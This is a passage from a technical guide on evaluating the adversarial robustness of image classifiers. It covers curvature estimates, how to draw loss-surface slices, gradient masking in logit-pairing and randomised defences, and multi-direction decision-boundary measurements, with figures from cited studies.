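The training loss did not reveal the collapse either. Pan evaluated weights along a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the whole path, but accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Images with small clean margins tended to fail first. Resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness dropped prevented the collapse in all of Pan's runs. These runs used a modified training loss that keeps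 the average robust. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts too, and the reset fails.

### Curvature as a number

Curvature measures how quickly the slope itself changes. Let v be the gradient direction scaled to length 1. The curvature along it is vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. An evaluator can estimate it without computing H, from the gradients at two points a distance h apart:

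v · [∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h.

The gradient direction is a sensible choice. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with observing that the loss curves most in that direction and showing that adversarial training reduces curvature.

The step h needs to be chosen carefully, particularly in networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The logits of such a network are made of linear pieces. Within a piece, their second derivatives are zero, so the exact curvature of the margin at an image is zero even if the surface bends sharply nearby. Only a step long enough to cross from one piece into another can detect the bending.

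Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, argue that for this reason no single smoothness number is enough. They measure the second difference of the margin,

m(x + 2h) − 2m(x + h) + m(x),

for steps h of many lengths and in several kinds of direction. Dividing by the squared step length and letting the step shrink gives the usual curvature. The corresponding first difference gives the slope. Each familiar measure is therefore one reading from a whole spectrum.

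In the earlier example, the margin stays at 5 until a distance of 0.03 and falls to −5 by 0.04. With a step of 0.01, the second difference is 5 − 10 + 5 = 0 and misses the drop, but with a step of 0.02 it is −5 − 10 + 5 = −10 and detects it.

Real models differ in the same way. Kim and Kratsios compared six CIFAR-10 training recipes after normalizing for each model's typical margin. At the largest step, the roughest model was 1.2 to 1.3 times as rough as the smoothest. At a step of 0.25, the ratio was 11 to 13, and the models ranked in a different order of roughness.

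Their strongest evidence for measuring at the right scale comes from language models. They tried to predict which parts of a model are damaged most when its weights are stored with fewer bits. Across seven models, the average rank correlation between their predictions and the actual damage was 0.92 when they tested full-size errors and 0.53 when they shrank the errors to a sixteenth of that size.

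They tested image classifiers on random noise and other corruptions, not attacks. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on roughness raised accuracy under several kinds of noise to 71.2%, compared with 62.3% for a penalty on slope. The roughness penalty also helped a vision transformer but did not change its measured roughness, so even their fuller measure does not fully explain the improvement. Measuring at the perturbation size that matters seems sound for attacks too, but it would require searching for the worst direction instead of using random ones.

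### Why a smooth model can have a close boundary

The line classifier is exactly linear, so its local-linearity error and curvature are zero, but its margin is small, so the decision boundary is only 0.05 from the image in the ℓ∞ norm.

A formula from Weng and colleagues' follow-up makes the role of the margin explicit. If the margin is m, the slope at the image is b, and the curvature nowhere in the region exceeds a, then a perturbation of length t leaves a margin of at least m − bt − at²/2. Setting this to zero gives a safe ℓ2 radius of

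[−b + √(b² + 2am)] / a,

or m/b when a is zero, as long as the result lies within the region.

| Model | Margin, m | Slope, b | Curvature limit, a | Safe ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line classifier | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Steep, no curvature | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Steep and strongly curved | 3 | 5 | 100 | 0.20 |

The steep, strongly curved model is guaranteed safe over twice the distance of the linear classifier, even though the linear classifier has a fifth of the slope and no curvature. The models in the last two rows have the same margin and slope, but curvature reduces the guaranteed distance by two thirds.

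Like m/L, the formula gives a guarantee only if the limit a is proven. Weng and colleagues estimated a by sampling, on a small CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations. With the runner-up class as target, the mean radius was 0.026 using curvature and 0.024 using slope alone, while a CW attack needed a perturbation of 0.101. With a random target, adding curvature lowered the mean radius from 0.049 to 0.036, so neither version consistently gave the larger radius. The fourfold gap between the runner-up radii and the attack could arise because the formulas underestimate the safe radius, because the attack missed smaller perturbations, or both.

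## Drawing the loss surface and the decision regions

Slope and curvature summarise a model's behaviour near an image in a few numbers. A picture can show features that these numbers leave out, such as a peak halfway to the edge of the permitted region or a narrow strip where the model predicts a different class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, too many to draw, so the evaluator plots the model's output on a two-dimensional slice of input space that passes through the image. The plot depends heavily on which slice the evaluator chooses.

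### Making a slice

Let x be the image, and let u and v be two directions, each a list of changes to the pixel values. Every point on the slice is an image of the form

x + a·u + b·v,

where a and b are the coordinates on the plot.

1. Choose u and v. If they overlap, subtract from v its component along u. Otherwise two directions 37 degrees apart would appear at right angles, and the plot would distort distances.
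2. Scale both directions so that one unit on each axis is a known change, such as the full perturbation radius.
3. Run the network at every point of a grid and save the logits. A grid of 41 by 41 points takes 1,681 runs.
4. Use the saved logits to plot the loss, the logit margin and the predicted class.
5. Outline the part of the slice that lies within the perturbation radius, and shade any points outside the legal brightness range.

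Most attacks try to increase the loss, so a plot of the loss shows the obstacles they meet, but it doesn't show exactly where the prediction changes. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the true class has more than half the probability. A loss above ln 10 (2.30) guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, either is possible. Yu and colleagues therefore plot the margin, which is zero exactly at the decision boundary. A map of predicted classes shows which other classes are nearby, but not how far the predicted class is ahead of them.

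The outline in step 5 matters because the permitted region rarely fills the plot. Suppose every entry of u and v is +ε or −ε. At the corner where a and b are both 1, pixels where u and v agree have moved by 2ε and the rest haven't moved. Only the diamond where |a| + |b| is at most 1 lies within the ℓ∞ radius, and it covers half the area of the square from −1 to 1 on each axis.

### Choosing the two directions

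The line classifier shows how much the choice of directions matters. Its margin on the vertical image is 0.1. Let u and v each brighten two of the four pixels by 0.05 and darken the other two by the same amount. Total brightness is constant across the slice, so the margin is 0.1 everywhere and the plot is flat. If u instead follows the sign of the loss gradient, which darkens all four pixels, the margin is 0.1 − 0.1a, and the decision boundary is the straight line a = 1.

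Two random directions usually miss the damaging directions in real networks too, for the same reason that random noise does. Yu and colleagues drew four slices around a CIFAR-10 image, all sharing one fixed direction. The second direction was random noise in one slice and the gradient sign from one of three attacks in each of the others. The decision boundary was far from the image in the random direction and close in the three attack directions.

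A common compromise is to plot one adversarial direction against one random direction. *AdaGAT* (Liu et al., 2025) calls this standard practice. The adversarial direction is often the sign of the gradient at the image. This fails when the model masks its gradients, because the sign of the gradient is then not a useful attack direction. If the gradient is exactly zero, the axis has no length and the slice shrinks to a line. In both cases, a better axis is a perturbation from an attack that succeeded, such as Square Attack or an attack using the margin loss.

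Plotting along two adversarial directions, for example towards two different classes, shows the decision boundary on more than one side of the image. This plot is the most pessimistic of the three and usually the most informative for judging robustness. Comparing it with a plot along a random direction shows how unusual the damaging directions are.

### Range, colour, spacing and averaging

Extending each axis to about twice the perturbation radius shows both the permitted region and the area just beyond it. Almost any surface looks like a tilted plane if the axes are short enough, and behaviour far outside the threat model dominates the picture if they are very long. On MNIST, Yu and colleagues found that the margin of an adversarially trained network stayed on a high, nearly flat plateau until an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.3, the training radius, so a plot that stopped at 0.2 would not have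 shown where the plateau ended.

Plotting software usually fits the colour scale to the data, so a loss that varies by 0.00005 can fill the same range of colours as one that varies by 5. Comparing models requires plots with the same colour limits, preferably showing margins divided by each model's typical clean margin.

Grid points that are too far apart can miss a peak. *SORA* plots the loss surfaces of networks after catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of training with FGSM. On CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, the loss had a bump close to the image and flattened out farther away in the FGSM direction. One such CIFAR-10 network kept 38.2% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255 and 91.3% at 5/255, while its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at both radii. A grid with points only at 0 and 8/255 would miss the bump. Software that interpolates between grid points can also smooth away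 real jumps, so the evaluator should look at the raw values.

If a randomised model makes new random choices at every grid point, the surface looks jagged even when the loss is smooth for any fixed set of choices. Reusing the same choices across the grid removes this noise. The evaluator can then plot the loss for one set of choices, or the average loss over many sets.

The loss surface can look steep or gentle depending on which attack direction is plotted. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on several diffusion purification defences. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.0% under a 20-step PGD attack that used one random draw per gradient, and 56.0% when the attack averaged ten draws. Two purification models lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew every random choice in advance. In a plot based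 on 128 images, the loss rose steeply in the direction of this informed attack and much more gently along the path of the averaged attack.

The averaged surface is the relevant one if the attacker can't predict the random choices. But a flat average doesn't mean the underlying network is stable, and an attacker who learns the random seed works with the steep surface instead.

### Logit pairing and its jagged surfaces

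Loss surfaces became a common check on defences in 2018, after a dispute over logit pairing. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed adding a penalty to the training loss,

λ L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f gives the logits, L measures the difference between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In adversarial logit pairing, x′ is an attacked version of x. Two variants that need less computation are clean logit pairing, which pairs unattacked images, and logit squeezing, which discourages large logits.

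The original evaluation of adversarial logit pairing reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks at 16/255. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported 0.6% for the released network under attacks of up to 1,000 PGD steps. The method's designers replied that their figure came from other, unreleased models.

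Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss along the sign of the gradient and a random sign vector. Around some images, the logit-paired network had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network, with unusually low loss close to the image. PGD needed more steps to leave this region but still succeeded. This fits their observation that increasing the steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy.

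In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods more widely. They plotted the loss along two random sign vectors for the first eight test images and searched for better PGD settings. The table compares the surfaces with accuracy under a single default PGD run and under their strongest attack, which used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial logit pairing networks in the table had no other adversarial training.

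| Dataset and method | Surface around the images | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | Many local maxima | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | Local maximum at the image itself | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | Local maxima for some images | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | Apparently suitable for gradient search | 23.6% | 10.7% |

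The first and third rows fit the usual reading, in which the attack gets stuck on a jagged surface and a weak model looks robust. The second row doesn't fit as well, because its surface is also distorted but the network kept 88.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 88.0% of a network with ordinary adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether this robustness is real or whether the distortion still defeats their strongest attack.

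The last row shows that a loss surface can be easy to search by gradient even when the model is not robust. On that network, 100 restarts lowered accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.7%, so a single long run had already found nearly all the adversarial examples that the restarts found. The surface was a reasonable guide to how well the gradient search would work, but it did not show how accurate the model would be under attack.

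### What smooth, jagged and flat surfaces suggest

Many papers treat a flat loss surface as a sign of robustness. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, plots the loss along the gradient and a random direction and cites the flatter surface as evidence that its training method works. Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss, so this inference is often right. It is safest when the plot includes an adversarial direction and an independent attack gives the same ranking of models.

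If the surface is smooth, the gradient is probably useful in the plotted directions, but the boundary may still be very close, as it is for the line classifier. A jagged surface is a reason to try larger steps, many restarts and gradients averaged over nearby points. Li and colleagues later used the same kind of axes as Engstrom and colleagues and found a very rugged surface for the unstable TRADES run and a smoother one for the regular run. These plots agree with the AutoAttack results, but Li and colleagues drew them after finding the gap between attacks, so they weren't a blind test of whether masking can be detected from loss surfaces.

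*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct images before classification, and links a spiky loss surface in one of them to gradient masking. For another, it uses a more direct test than judging ruggedness by eye, replacing the defence's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had been giving it almost no useful information.

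A flat loss surface may come from a robust model, uninformative directions, or saturated probabilities. The ballot reader tested by Mahmood and colleagues had logits so large that the computed loss was exactly zero. The loss plot around such an image stays flat until the margin has fallen a long way. A plot of the margin, computed from the same logits, would show this decline.

### A nearly flat surface on ImageNet

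Besides comparing slopes, Guesmi and Shafique used a loss surface to argue that *DRIFT*, their random-filter defence, does not mask gradients. They plotted the loss on a 41-by-41 grid extending 3/255 each way along two random, perpendicular directions of length 1. At every point they averaged the loss over the same 128 random draws. The surface was smooth and nearly planar, and the loss varied by only 0.00004 to 0.00005 across the grid.

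We would expect a change about this small from the axes alone. A step of total length 3/255 along a random direction changes a typical pixel by only about 0.008/255. The slope check on this defence had the same weakness, since the typical slope along a random direction is only about 0.004. At that slope, the loss should change by about 0.0001 across the square, a distance of 6/255. Moving the same distance along the gradient would change it by about 0.04.

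The square is also tiny compared with the attack. The attacks in the paper can change every value by 4/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, roughly 500 times the distance from the image to the side of the square. The surface could have many peaks at the scale of PGD's steps and still look planar in this plot. The slight tilt shows that the gradient wasn't zero at that image, and the plot rules out large jumps very close to it. The plot is weak evidence against any other form of masking.

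Averaging further weakens the evidence, because the main attacks averaged only five draws per step and therefore followed much noisier gradients than the picture suggests. In a separate test on a ViT-B/16, Guesmi and Shafique varied the number of draws.

| Radius | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Robust accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so the five-draw results were too high. This table is more informative than the surface. A better plot would use an adversarial direction from the 20-draw attack, extend to at least 4/255 per pixel value, and show single draws beside the average.

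### Mapping the boundary in many directions

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measures the boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions around each image, rather than in single slices.

1. Search for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes a misclassification. Then search for the smallest one perpendicular to the first, then the smallest perpendicular to both, and so on, keeping every perturbed image within the legal brightness range.
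2. Take the space spanned by the first n directions, draw 100 random directions inside it, and find the boundary along each by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
3. At points on the boundary, measure how sharply it bends in each direction.

They avoid simply clipping pixel values to the legal range because clipping changes a perturbation's direction. They checked an earlier clipping method on 100 MNIST images and found that none of its pairs of supposedly perpendicular directions were still perpendicular after clipping.

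Paiton and colleagues measured the distances on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that two ResNet-50 networks both classified correctly. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The table gives the number of images whose decision boundary lies beyond a given distance along the first and the tenth direction. They report these results as accuracies, and dividing by each network's clean accuracy recovers the counts.

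| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away and reduced curvature. The abstract is worded as if both distance and curvature fall, but the introduction states that distance increases, and the measurements confirm it.

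In the ordinary network, the decision boundary was within 0.25 of 89 images even in the tenth direction. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, mostly over the first few. Random directions inside each space also reached the boundary at similar distances in most cases, so adversarial examples are not confined to a few isolated directions.

This pattern means that the boundary bends around the image or consists of several pieces, unless the first search badly missed the nearest point. The shortest path from the image to a single flat boundary would meet it at a right angle, so every direction perpendicular to that path would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it.

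The third part of the method measures this bending with principal curvatures. At a point on a curved surface, these are the amounts of bending along a set of perpendicular directions that includes the most and least curved. On a sphere of radius r, they all equal 1/r, so Paiton and colleagues tested their formula on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10. It gave the correct value of 0.1 to within rounding error, while one earlier formula was off by 0.01 and another by about 150,000. Because the calculation needs second derivatives, the researchers replaced the networks' ReLU functions with a smooth alternative, which had little effect on accuracy.

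Curvature measurements for 50 of the images, with ten directions each, showed that the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. In both networks, the boundary was much more curved in adversarial directions than in random ones. The difference between the networks was also smaller in random directions, so random slices can make a robust and a vulnerable model look more alike than they are.

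Architecture mattered much less than training. With ordinary training, a much larger WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same boundary distances as the ResNet-50. The WideResNet had greater distances than the ResNet-50 when both were adversarially trained, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest, but the gap was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The curvature comparison used only ten images and eight directions. Both architectures are convolutional networks with skip connections, so the result may not extend to vision transformers.

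In the ResNet-50, adversarial training also made the mix of classes on the other side of the boundary more even for eight of the ten original classes. In the WideResNet it did so for only six, so this finding is less secure.

The measured distances can be too large or too small. Each search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a poor result early on affects every later direction. Paiton and colleagues also discarded random directions in which the boundary lay outside the legal brightness range, keeping at least 40% of directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The discarded boundary points were probably further away on average, so leaving them out makes the boundary look closer.

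### Choosing the images before looking

A slice shows only two directions around one image, and the choice of examples can greatly change the impression it gives. Paiton and colleagues picked the slice around each image where the boundary extended furthest relative to the measured axes. This shows unusual shapes well, but a reader who took these slices as typical would greatly overestimate how common bulges are in the data.

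An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by fixing the images, directions, axis limits and colour scale before drawing anything. A reasonable set might contain four images chosen at random from each of these groups:

- images that the attack broke
- survivors with a small adversarial margin
- survivors whose margin hardly moved during the attack
- all test images, whatever the outcome

The evaluator should publish every plot and redraw each slice with at least two other random directions. The third group is the most likely to reveal a stalled attack. Only the last group represents the test set, because the others deliberately include unusual images.

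A small random sample will often miss rare problems. If 5% of images have a hidden peak, a sample of eight has a 66% chance of containing none of them, and the evaluator would need 59 images for a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking a single line per image is more efficient, since computing the margin at ten points along the gradient sign for 1,000 images takes 10,000 runs, about as many as six full grids. The evaluator can then count the images whose margin is lower partway along the line than at the perturbation radius, and draw full slices for a random selection of them.
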